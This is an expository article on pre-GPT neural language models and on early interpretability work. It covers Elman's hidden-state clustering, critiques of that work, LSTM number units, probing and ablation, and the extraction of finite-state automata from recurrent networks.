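# Neural language models before GPT and what researchers found inside them

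## What were language models before GPT, and what is there to read inside them?

A language model predicts the next word or character of a text from the preceding ones. Engineers have long used such models in speech recognisers and translation programs, where the models' probabilities help to choose between candidate sentences. In June 2018 OpenAI released GPT (generative pre-trained transformer), and today's large language models follow its general design. Many neural language models from the previous thirty years were recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and carry a list of numbers from each word to the next. From 1988 onwards, researchers examined those numbers to find out whether they correspond to anything a linguist would recognise, such as a noun or a plural subject.

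### Prediction by counting

At each point in a text a language model gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The product of the probabilities of the words that actually occur is the probability of the whole text:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The bar stands for "given". Researchers compare models by perplexity, the geometric average of 1/P over the words of a text the models were not trained on. A lower perplexity is better. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 100 words, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 100.

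Before neural networks, the standard language models were tables of counts. An n-gram model records how often each word followed each run of n − 1 words in the training text, and turns the counts into probabilities. As n grows, the training text soon has too few examples to fill the table. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) noted in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* that a complete model of ten-word sequences with a vocabulary of 100,000 words could need about 10⁵⁰ free parameters. When a sequence is missing from the table, n-gram models fall back on a shorter one. Researchers typically worked with three words at a time, so a word more than two places back had no influence on the prediction.

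A count table also has no measure of similarity between words. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that if the training text contains "The cat is walking in the bedroom", then "A dog was running in a room" should become more probable, but an n-gram table treats "cat" and "dog" only as different entries.

### Word vectors

Their remedy was to give each word a short list of numbers, called a word vector. The vocabulary had about 17,000 words, and each vector had 30, 60 or 100 numbers. To predict the next word, the network joins the vectors of the last few words end to end, passes the result through a layer of intermediate units called the hidden layer, and computes a score for every word in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Training then slightly adjusts every number in the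 network, including the word vectors, to make the true next word more probable. Words that occur in similar surroundings receive similar adjustments, so they tend to end up with similar vectors. Since a small change in a vector makes only a small change in the prediction, and "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, what the network learns from sentences about cats carries over to dogs.

On the Brown corpus, about 1.2 million words of varied English, the best n-gram model had a perplexity of 312. The neural network, averaged with a trigram model, lowered this to 252. Lengthening the context from two words to four helped the network but barely helped the n-gram models. On a larger collection of news text the gap was narrower, with 117 for the best n-gram model and 109 for the network, which took three weeks to train on 40 processors. Bengio and colleagues left interpreting the learned vectors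 to future work. They also noted that a single vector is probably a poor way to represent a word with several meanings.

A neural network takes numbers as input, so a word is usually supplied as a one-hot vector, which has one position for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix of weights selects one column of the matrix, and that column serves as the word's vector. The one-hot vector itself carries no information about meaning or grammar. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) used 31-position one-hot vectors for the 29 words of a small artificial language, so "cat" was as far from "dog" at the input as from "smash". Any word classes he found inside the network therefore had to come from word order.

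### Simple recurrent networks

The network of 2003 works on a window of fixed length. Elman's design, the simple recurrent network, has no window. At each word it computes a hidden state h_t from the current word x_t and from its own previous hidden state:

h_t = σ(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

Here W and U are matrices of weights, b is a list of constants, and σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Another matrix and a softmax turn h_t into probabilities for the next word. Only x and h change from word to word. Since h_{t−1} depends on h_{t−2}, and so on back to the first word, the hidden state can in principle reflect all of the preceding text.

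This arrangement explains why a network trained only to predict must build internal vectors worth examining. Its prediction after "the boys near the car" depends only on the hidden state at that point. Since "the boy near the car" calls for a different verb form, the two hidden states must differ in a way that the output weights can convert into different probabilities for "greet" and "greets". Two beginnings that call for the same continuations can share a state. Learning to predict well therefore pushes the network to sort texts by what may follow them, which depends largely on grammar. The sorting need not be legible, however. A network might record whether the subject is singular or plural in one unit (a single number in the state) or spread that information over several hundred.

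*Recurrent neural network based language model* (Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues, 2010) applied Elman's design to speech recognition. Trained on 6.4 million words of newspaper text, a 5-gram model had a perplexity of 221. A recurrent network with 60 hidden units did slightly worse, at 229, and one with 400 units reached 171. Yet the network did not seem to capture truly long contexts. Mikolov and colleagues observed that a cache, which raises the probability of recently used words, still supplied information that the network lacked.

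Part of the trouble comes from training. To learn from a distant word, the training procedure must send a correction backwards from the wrong prediction through every step in between, and each step multiplies the correction by some factor. If the factor is one half, only about a thousandth of the correction reaches a word ten places back. Researchers call this shrinking the vanishing gradient problem.

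### The LSTM

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory, or LSTM, in 1997, primarily to overcome vanishing gradients, as *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) recounts. An LSTM layer has a hidden state h and, beside it, a second list of numbers called the cell state c. Learned gates, with values between 0 and 1, regulate what enters and leaves the cell state. In the form common in language models the equations are these:

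| Part | Equation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f) | share of the old cell value that stays |
| Input gate | i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1} + b_i) | share of the new candidate that enters |
| Candidate | g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t−1} + b_g) | proposed new value, between −1 and 1 |
| Cell state | c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t | the updated memory |
| Output gate | o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t−1} + b_o) | share of the memory that becomes visible |
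| Hidden state | h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t) | what the next layer and the next step receive |

The sign ⊙ means multiplying the lists position by position, and tanh maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. When a forget gate is close to 1 and the input gate is close to 0, the cell value passes almost unchanged from one word to the next, and the correction sent backwards during training also passes almost unchanged.

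In this example with made-up numbers, a single unit processes the words "boys near Paris", and the network must then predict a verb. A positive cell value stands for a plural subject and a negative value for a singular one. The cell starts at 0.20, left over from earlier text.

| Word | f | i | g | New cell value c | o | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
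| near | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.98 × 0.83 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Paris | 0.98 | 0.05 | −0.90 | 0.98 × 0.82 + 0.05 × (−0.90) = 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

At "boys", the forget gate clears the old value and the input gate lets in the new one. "Paris" is singular and produces a strongly negative candidate, but the input gate is nearly shut, so the cell's value barely changes. If the gates had kept their settings from "boys", the value would have become 0.10 × 0.82 + 0.90 × (−0.90) = −0.73, and the unit would have favoured "is" over "are". The output gate opens only at the last word before the verb, when the value is needed. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) reports two units whose gates follow roughly this pattern in a network trained on Wikipedia.

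The example also shows that it matters which list a researcher records. At "near" the cell state is 0.82 while the hidden state is only 0.07, so a researcher who recorded only the hidden state could easily miss the unit. The gates depend on the layer's whole previous hidden state, so other units can control when this unit's gates open and shut. Real networks produce many more values to examine. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) studies an Italian model with two layers of 650 LSTM units, which produces 1,300 hidden values and 1,300 cell values for each word of a text.

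The LSTM of 1997 had no forget gate; Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added it in 2000. In the paper *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) tested which parts matter by removing or altering them one at a time. Their 5,400 training runs covered speech, handwriting and music, but not language modelling. The forget gate and the tanh applied to the cell state at the output mattered most.

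### From Elman to GPT

The main models, with the vectors that each one offers for inspection, are the following.

| Date | Model | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Simple recurrent network | a hidden state after each word |
| 2003 | Neural probabilistic language model | one vector per word, and a hidden layer over a fixed window |
| 2010 | Recurrent language model | a hidden state after each word, on real text |
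| 2013 | word2vec | one fixed vector per word and no hidden state |
| mid-2010s | Large LSTM language models | hidden and cell states in each layer |
| February 2018 | ELMo | one vector per occurrence of a word, from the text on both sides |
| June 2018 | GPT | one vector per occurrence in each layer, from the preceding text |

Word2vec differs slightly from the other models because it is designed to produce word vectors, using a much simplified prediction task, and does not model whole texts. The LSTM came into wide use in language modelling only in the 2010s. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) showed how to apply dropout to it, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not merely memorise its training text. Language models then improved quickly. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical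 Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) had introduced a benchmark of almost a billion words, on which a 5-gram model had a perplexity of 67.6. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) reduced the best perplexity for a single model on that benchmark from 51.3 to 30.0.

ELMo uses language models to produce word vectors for other programs. It consists of two LSTM language models, one predicting each word from the text before it and the other from the text after it. *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) defines a word's ELMo vector as a weighted combination of the internal states of both models. "Bank" therefore gets different vectors beside "river" and beside "loan", which addresses the problem of words with several meanings that the 2003 paper had left unsolved.

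Like earlier language models, GPT was trained to predict the next word, but it used a different architecture, the transformer, which dates from 2017 and has no recurrent state. A transformer computes a vector for every word in each of a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to that vector a weighted sum of information from the earlier words, using weights that the network computes anew for each text. Information from a word fifty places back can therefore reach the current word in one step instead of fifty, and a computer can process all the words of a training text in parallel. ELMo's vectors served as input to a separate network for each task, whereas OpenAI first trained GPT on next-word prediction and then trained the same network further on each task, with small additions at the output.

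The loss of the recurrent state is the larger change for anyone who wants to read internal states. In a recurrent network, earlier words affect later predictions only through the state between them (in an LSTM, the hidden and cell states of all layers), so a researcher who records that state has everything the network has kept about those words. A transformer keeps the vectors of all earlier words available, and no single vector summarizes them.

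### Decodable, causally effective, used

The claim that a hidden state "contains" the subject's number (singular or plural) may mean only that someone can decode the number from the state. To test this, researchers run the trained network over many sentences, save the states, label each with the correct answer and train a probe on them. A probe, or diagnostic classifier, is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from a model's internal vectors. Its accuracy on new sentences means little without a baseline, which is a simpler or untrained system that takes the same test. If seven subjects in ten are singular, a program that always answers "singular" scores 70%, so a probe that scores 75% is only slightly better. A stricter baseline would be a probe trained on the states of a network with random weights.

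A probe only reads a network's internal state, so even a perfect probe cannot show that the state affects the output. To test that, researchers change an internal value while the model runs and compare the new output with the original. The most common intervention of this kind is ablation, which sets a unit or a direction in the vector space to zero. Probing and ablation can give different results. When Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues ablated the 1,300 units of their English network one by one, only two proved crucial for verb agreement in the hardest sentences, yet a probe could still decode the subject's number from the other units for several words.

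The strongest claim is that the network uses this value as a record of a plural subject when it predicts a plural verb. Ablation supports this claim but doesn't settle it. If the unit is never zero in normal operation, setting it to zero could cause damage that has little to do with grammatical number. Ablation can also miss a real effect, because a second copy elsewhere in the network can make up for the loss of the first. A more specific intervention would be better evidence, such as changing the cell value at "Paris" in the example above from 0.76 to −0.76 and checking that "is" becomes more likely than "are" while predictions unrelated to number stay the same.

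Many studies between 2016 and 2019 decoded information from inside neural networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations), Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit these studies with a rich catalogue of the information present in networks. They caution that researchers must still consider what they can conclude from the presence of that information.

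## What did Elman find inside the first networks trained to predict the next word?

Elman was a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who used simple recurrent networks to study how a mind might process language. *Finding Structure in Time* circulated as a technical report in 1988 and appeared in a journal in 1990. A second study using a richer grammar followed in 1991. In both studies, he trained a network to predict the next word of artificial sentences, froze its weights, recorded its hidden states and looked for grammar in them.

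### The charge that networks lack structure

Connectionism is the school of cognitive science that models thought with networks of simple units. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked it in an influential paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They argued that classical models of the mind, which work with symbols, assume mental representations that have parts, like sentences, and whose meaning depends on those parts and their arrangement. Connectionist models, they argued, lack such representations. Suppose a network has one node each for "dog", "cat" and "chase". The same three nodes are active for "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog". According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, a system must represent separately which concepts are active and how they combine.

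A network with a hidden layer doesn't need one node per concept. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described how to train such a network by correcting its errors, without deciding in advance what the hidden units stand for. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on propositions about two families, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same shape. The input represented each person as a single active unit, with no information about nationality or age. After training, Hinton could interpret several of the hidden units. One separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. These facts about a person are fixed, but a word's grammatical role can change between sentences, as when "dog" is the subject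 of one and the object of the next.

Elman's stated motive for the 1990 paper was a different problem, how to represent time. Earlier networks often took in a whole sequence at once, with a separate input position for each moment. Such a network treats the patterns 011100000 and 000111000 as almost unrelated, although the second is the first shifted by two places. A recurrent network avoids this by taking in one item at a time. Elman mentioned Fodor and Pylyshyn only late in the paper and addressed their objection directly a year later.

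### A tree of 29 words

Elman began with simpler sequences. In one, every third bit was 1 if the previous two bits differed and 0 if they were the same. A network with two hidden units learned this rule. One unit was highly active when the input repeated, and the other when it alternated. In another test, the input was 4,963 letters that spelled out sentences with no gaps between the words. The prediction error was high at the first letter of each word and fell as the word went on, so the error alone gave a rough guide to where words began.

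For the main experiment, a program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words by filling templates with words from different classes. For example, a template with a human noun, a verb of destruction and a fragile object could produce "woman smash plate". The sentences formed one sequence of 27,354 words, with nothing to mark where each sentence ended. The network had 150 hidden units and went through the sequence six times.

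The network's root mean squared error was 0.88 when measured against the words that actually came next. A network with all its outputs off would score 1.0, but no network could know which of several possible words would follow. Elman therefore worked out how often each word came next among all sentences that were identical up to that point. Measured against these frequencies, the error was only 0.053. His output units had no softmax, so their values did not have to add up to 1, and he also computed the cosine of the angle between the output and the vector of frequencies. The cosine is 1 when the two have the same proportions and 0 when they have no active position in common. It averaged 0.916 over the training data.

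He then ran the sequence through the frozen network once more and saved the hidden state after every word. "Boy" occurs many times in different contexts, so he averaged all of its states into one vector of 150 numbers, and did the same for the other 28 words. Hierarchical clustering turned the averages into a tree. A program of this kind typically joins the two closest vectors into a group, then joins the next closest pair of vectors or groups, and continues until everything belongs to one tree. The main branches were these:

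- Verbs, divided by whether a direct object is obligatory, optional or impossible
- Nouns
  - Animate
    - Humans: man, woman, boy, girl
    - Small animals: cat, dog, mouse
    - Large animals: dragon, lion, monster
  - Inanimate
    - Food: bread, cookie, sandwich
    - Breakable things: glass, plate
    - Others: book, car, rock

The program that generated the sentences already used similar classes, so Elman knew the correct answer in advance. He supplied the labels himself. The network had only word order to learn from, and it put "dragon" close to "lion" because in these sentences both eat people and smash plates. Jay McClelland, another connectionist, compared the task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

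Elman next created 10,000 new sentences with an invented word, "zog", in place of "man", and ran them through the network without training it further. The input for "zog" had never been active in training, so its weights had received no correction and the network had learned nothing about the word itself. In the new tree, "zog" had the same relation to the other words that "man" had had. Elman compared this to a person guessing the meaning of a new word from its surroundings. The result also shows how much of a word's place in the tree can come from context.

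### Types, tokens and parallel shifts

A type is a word such as "boy", and a token is one occurrence of it. No two tokens of a word had exactly the same hidden state. When Elman clustered tokens of "boy" and "girl", those at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, and those at the end grouped by the words before them. The arrangement was similar for both words. He concluded that contexts shift different words in parallel ways, so two occurrences of "John" have the same spatial relation to each other as the corresponding occurrences of "Mary" do. Symbolic systems often attach an index to each token to distinguish it from others of its type. In Elman's network, the position of the hidden state distinguished the tokens and also preserved the word's general category.

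The parallel follows largely from the equation for the hidden state. Before the logistic function, the state is the sum W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b. If the preceding text changes so that the previous state is h_B instead of h_A, the sum changes by

U (h_B − h_A)

whatever the current word is. "Boy" and "girl" therefore shift by exactly the same amount at this stage, in a trained or an untrained network. Only the logistic function then makes the two shifts differ. So the observation is sound, but it is mostly a property of the design. Training affects what information the shift carries.

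### Plate's warning

Elman notes in a footnote that, as Tony Plate had pointed out, averaging could produce such a tree without any learning. A hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category follow the same kinds of words, so their average hidden states will be similar whatever the weights are.

A simplified case shows why. Leave out the logistic function and suppose that each state is the sum of a vector a for the current word and a vector c for the context. In an untrained network the word vectors are arbitrary. Averaging over many sentences replaces c with the mean context of the word's category, C, which is the same for "cat" and "dog" but different for "eat":

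average("cat") − average("dog") = a_cat − a_dog

average("cat") − average("eat") = (a_cat − a_eat) + (C_animal − C_verb)

The arbitrary differences between word vectors are about the same size for any pair of words. The second line has an additional term, so "cat" will tend to be closer to "dog" than to "eat". A clustering program would then separate nouns from verbs even if the network had learned nothing.

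Plate's remedy was to cluster the individual tokens. Each token should be closer to other tokens of the same word than to tokens of any other word. Elman did this for the whole sequence. The resulting tree was too large to print, but he reports that its upper part would be identical to the first tree, with further branches for single occurrences. He also reports that no token was in another word's branch.

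The check rules out that the averages hid a jumble of overlapping states, but it does not show that training produced the order. In the simplified case above, all tokens of "cat" share a_cat even in an untrained network, so they group together whenever the current word affects the state more than the context does. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, demonstrated this with a network whose weights were random. He used the small finite-state grammar on which Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had trained their networks. Its states clustered by the most recent symbol, and within those clusters by the symbol before it. In such networks each input symbol typically maps the whole space of states into a smaller region, so states that follow the same symbol lie close together.

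Good predictions do not settle the question either. Kolen notes that if the states of a random network already form separate clusters, one can always construct an output function that gives each cluster the right label. Much of a network's success could then come from its output weights.

That leaves the upper branches of the token tree, where nouns separate from verbs and animals from food. Many clustering programs measure the distance between two groups by averaging over their members, which brings back Plate's problem at this level, and Elman does not say which rule he used. The grouping of verbs is better evidence of learning, because it depends on what comes next. In his templates, verbs of perception such as "smell" take an object and verbs such as "think" do not, but both kinds follow human nouns, so averaging could do little to separate them based on the preceding words. A tree from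 an untrained network given the same sentences would have settled the matter, but the 1990 paper does not include one. Later researchers used untrained networks as baselines for probes for the same reason.

### A replication, and the same tree from counts

The tree also proved hard to reproduce. Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with the same number of words and hidden units. Their error against the true frequencies was 0.2, about four times Elman's. When they averaged the states by current word, the tree separated nouns from verbs poorly and mixed up some of the smaller classes. They suggested that the difference might come from the input codes, since theirs had one unit per word and they described Elman's as random bit vectors. But Elman's vectors for this experiment also had a single active bit per word,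 so the discrepancy remains unexplained. The result suggests that averaging alone doesn't guarantee a neat tree.

Chater and Conkey obtained much better clusters when they grouped the states by the word that came next. Plate's objection applies even more strongly to this method. The states just before "cat" and just before "dog" arise from the same kinds of preceding text, so their averages would be close in any network. Chater and Conkey also got good results when they clustered the change each word caused in the hidden state.

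Without using the network, they then calculated from the training sentences the probability of each possible next word after each of the 29 words, and clustered the words by those probabilities. The resulting tree closely resembled the one from their network's hidden states averaged by current word. They concluded that the hidden states reflect the statistics of the sequences quite directly.

Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, drew a stronger conclusion from Steven Finch and Nick Chater's work with real text. Finch and Chater had counted which words occur near one another in messages from electronic discussion groups, and clustered common words by these counts. The clusters matched known grammatical and semantic categories and in some cases improved on Elman's. In Thornton's view, researchers therefore learn mainly about the training text from an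 analysis like Elman's, and little about the network.

That goes too far if the question is what the network represents. A network that learns the statistics of its text has that information in its hidden states, even if a researcher can also get it by counting. Thornton's point does undermine the claim that the tree reveals something special about how neural networks form concepts.

### Relative clauses and staged training

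The tree of 1990 groups words by class, and a word's class is the same wherever it occurs. Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked about relations that change from sentence to sentence. "Window" is the object in "the boy broke the window" and the subject in "the window broke". Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, moved to a language in which good prediction requires such relations. Its grammar had four main rules:

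| Unit | May consist of |
|---|---|
| Sentence | noun phrase + verb phrase + full stop |
| Noun phrase | a name, a noun, or a noun + relative clause |
| Verb phrase | a verb, with or without a noun phrase as object |
| Relative clause | "who" + noun phrase + verb phrase, or "who" + verb phrase |

Verbs agree with their subjects in number. "Chase" and "feed" require an object, "see" and "hear" can take one, and "walk" and "live" cannot. In "dog who boys feed sees girl" (the language has no articles), "sees" must agree with "dog" even though "boys" is nearer. "Feed" has no object after it because "dog" already fills that role. A relative clause can contain a noun with its own relative clause, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear", so clauses can nest to any depth.

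In pilot work, the network failed to learn this language when Elman presented its full complexity from the start. He then divided the training into four phases, each with five passes through 10,000 sentences. The first phase had no relative clauses, and the share of sentences with them rose to 25%, 50% and 75% in the later phases. A network with 70 units in its main hidden layer learned the language on this schedule. On new sentences, the average cosine between its outputs and the true probabilities was 0.852. After "boys who Mary chases", it predicted a verb that agreed with "boys" and did not predict another object for "chases".

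Researchers came to dispute whether networks need such a schedule, because Elman later suggested that limited resources early in life might help children learn language too. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, reported that recurrent networks could learn artificial languages of this kind without starting on simplified input. In further simulations, Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, found that starting small became a hindrance as they made the languages more like English by adding semantic constraints. Elman's pilot failure was therefore specific to his set-up and does not show that networks in general need staged training.

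One weakness of that set-up was that the training procedure sent corrections back only one step, to the copy of the previous hidden state. Chater and Conkey compared it with a procedure that traces errors back through five steps, on the task of repeating random bits after a delay. With a delay of two steps, most networks trained in Elman's way had a squared error near 0.25, the same as constantly guessing one half. The five-step procedure reached about 0.03. Elman's procedure can still teach a network to use a distant word, but mainly when information about that word also helps with the predictions in between, because those predictions then train the network to keep it.

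### Paths through the hidden states

Elman took the network's correct predictions as prima facie evidence that it represented grammatical structure, just as researchers infer such representations in people from their behaviour. He argued that with an artificial system, researchers can also inspect the mechanism directly. It may not be the one people use, but it may be a solution the researchers would not have guessed.

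Elman wanted to follow the network's state from word to word. Clustering was a poor tool for this because a cluster tree discards the order in which the states occur. The state also had 70 dimensions, too many to plot, and single units were not obvious axes to choose because a property may vary along a direction that involves many units.

Principal component analysis finds new axes for a set of vectors. It computes the covariance matrix C of the saved states, which records how each pair of units varies together, and then finds the directions v that satisfy

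C v = λ v

Each λ is the variance of the states along its direction. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The position of a state h on a component is v · (h − h̄), where h̄ is the average state. If two units always rise and fall together, a single axis can describe both.

Elman plotted the positions after each word of several sentences:

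| Components | Sentences | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys" | separate at the first noun and meet after the verb |
| 2 | "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" | stay apart throughout the relative clause and meet at the main verb |
| 1 and 3 | "boy walks", "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy" | subjects and objects lie in different regions, and the verbs differ in position by whether they take an object |
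| 1 and 11 | "boy chases boy", alone and with relative clauses | each relative clause repeats the shape of the main clause in a shifted position |

The paths for the two long sentences are stronger evidence of learning than the 1990 trees. The paths differ according to whether the first noun is singular or plural, and they stay apart through three identical words. The different verbs "chases" and "chase" then bring them together on component 2, just when the subject's number stops being relevant. There is no reason to expect this pattern from an untrained network.

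One weakness of Elman's method is that principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, which need not match their importance for prediction. Another is that he found the informative components by looking through plots, and 70 components make 2,415 possible pairs, so a few apparent patterns could arise by chance. However, he reports that the relative-clause pattern appeared in all sentences of the same grammatical form. He also did not move a state along component 2 to check whether the predicted verb changed from singular to plural. His plots therefore show that the hidden state contained the subject's number, but they do not show whether the network used this direction to choose the verb.

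Each further level of nesting shifted the pattern again, so the position of the state also recorded how deeply nested the current word was. This record degraded after about three levels. The loss was most harmful when one clause interrupted another and the outer verb still had to agree with its subject. It mattered much less when each new clause came at the end, as in "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy". Elman did not think a model of language should have a strict limit on depth, because people's limits are flexible too. People struggle with "the cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away", but manage better with "the planet the astronomer the university hired saw exploded", where the meaning helps.

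Elman replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn that a representation can reflect structure without containing words as parts. He compared the network to a combination lock. The effect of each number depends on the numbers before it, and the open lock reflects the whole sequence although none of the numbers is physically inside it. This answers the claim that a network cannot distinguish the roles a word plays. Fodor and Pylyshyn had also argued that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can understand "Mary loves John", and that a system of symbols explains why. The important test for that argument is generalization. Some of Elman's test sentences were new to the network, but he left open whether it could generalize to noun phrases with a structure it had not seen in training.

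## Can a recurrent network's states be turned into an explicit automaton?

Elman had found grammatical patterns in hidden states by clustering and plotting them. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for every current state and input symbol. If a network's states behaved like those of an automaton, a researcher could write down the table and work out by hand what the network would do with any string.

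This automaton accepts strings of 0s and 1s in which no two 1s are adjacent:

| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accepts a string that ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | A | B | yes |
| B (the last symbol was 1) | A | C | yes |
| C (two 1s have been adjacent) | C | C | no |

In automata theory, two histories lead to the same state if every possible continuation gives the same result for both. The automaton is in state B after reading 1, 01 or 10001, and its later behavior doesn't depend on which of these strings it read.

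### A network trained on a finite-state grammar

In 1988, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network on a grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber had used in learning experiments. A string starts at node 0, and each step adds a letter and leads to another node:

| Node | Possible steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | T to node 1, P to node 2 |
| 1 | S back to node 1, X to node 3 |
| 2 | T back to node 2, V to node 4 |
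| 3 | X to node 2, S to node 5 |
| 4 | P to node 3, V to node 5 |
| 5 | end of string |

Every letter occurs in two places in the grammar. In a string that begins TXX, the first X leads to node 3, where X or S can follow, and the second leads to node 2, where T or V can follow. The current letter alone is therefore not enough to predict which letters can come next.

The network had three hidden units and learned from 60,000 random strings to predict the next letter. For the test, a letter counted as predicted if its output was above 0.3, and the network accepted a string if it predicted every letter. Of 70,000 random letter strings, the network accepted all the grammatical ones, which made up 0.3% of the total, and rejected the rest. It also predicted the right letters throughout grammatical strings more than 100 letters long.

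The network's hidden states clustered by grammar node, regardless of the current letter, and within each cluster by the path the string had taken. At node 5, for example, states after VV and after PS formed separate groups, although both predict only the end of the string. A finite-state automaton would not have preserved this difference.

Using a reduced version of the grammar, the study also clustered the states of a network before training, which Elman's paper had not done. The untrained states grouped by letter and, within each letter, by path. After 100 passes through the training strings, the path information had almost disappeared, and two occurrences of S gave nearly identical states. By about 700 passes, the state for the second S had moved next to the state for the second V, because both predict the end of the string. So the grouping by path exists without learning, as Kolen also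 found in random networks, but the grouping by what can follow comes from training.

The match between clusters and nodes depended on the network's size. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, repeated the experiment with 15 hidden units. The network could still serve as a perfect recogniser, but only nodes 4 and 5 had a single cluster each. The states for nodes 1, 2 and 3 formed separate clusters depending on the preceding step in the grammar. A network with three units has little room for such duplicates, and sometimes too little to keep different nodes separate. Because X or S follows both node 1 and node 3, a few three-unit networks gave these nodes almost the same state, so they could not tell the first X from the second.

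Information about the path to a state can also be useful. In another experiment, strings had at most eight letters. After TSSXXV, a 15-unit network gave P an output of 0.54 and V an output of 0.48. After TSSSXXV, which leaves room for only one more letter, it gave V 0.97 and P 0.02. The additional S had occurred five letters before the prediction. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland called such networks graded state machines, because small differences within what looks like one state can carry information that affects later predictions.

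### How to extract the table

Clustering shows which states are close together, but an automaton also needs transitions. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described a procedure that supplies them:

1. Divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. With N units this makes q^N cells.
2. Start from the network's initial state, feed in each possible symbol, and record which cell the new state falls into. Continue from every new cell until no more appear.
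3. Mark each cell as accepting or rejecting, according to the network's output there.
4. Merge cells that no continuation can tell apart. This is called minimising the automaton.

A network with two hidden units, u and v, and hand-picked weights can show the steps. Its task is to reject strings with two adjacent 1s:

u_t = σ(20u_{t−1} + 10v_{t−1} + 10x_t − 15)

v_t = σ(10x_t − 5)

Both units start at 0, x is the current symbol, and the network accepts a string if u ends below 0.5. Unit v records whether the last symbol was 1. Unit u becomes active when v is active and another 1 arrives, and its own weight of 20 then keeps it active. For the string 0110 the values are:

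| Symbol | u | v | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | low, low |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | low, high |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | high, high |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | high, low |

With q = 2, the boundary for each unit is at 0.5, and the procedure finds four cells:

| Cell | Next after 0 | Next after 1 | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low, low | low, high | yes |
| low, high | low, low | high, high | yes |
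| high, high | high, low | high, high | no |
| high, low | high, low | high, high | no |

Once the state is in either of the last two cells, the network rejects every continuation, so the two can be merged. This leaves three states, A, B and C of the automaton above. The network's real values still depend on the path. For example, unit u is 0.0067 after the string 1 and 0.0072 after 01. These differences don't affect the result here, because u stays below 0.01 until the string contains two adjacent 1s and above 0.99 afterwards. The automaton and the network therefore agree on strings of any length.

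Giles and colleagues tried the procedure on a grammar they did not know. A program generated a random ten-state automaton and labelled 1,000 strings as belonging to its language or not. The networks had to classify whole strings rather than predict the next symbol. They were second-order networks, in which each weight multiplies the product of a hidden unit and an input unit. This suits automata because an automaton's next state depends on the combination of its current state and the input symbol. Three of four networks learned the training strings.

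Different values of q produced different automata, many with over 100 states. But the same ten-state automaton appeared at q = 2 in a network with ten hidden units and at q = 2, 3 and 4 in a network with six. Giles and colleagues chose it because it was small and recurred most often, and it turned out to be the automaton used to label the strings.

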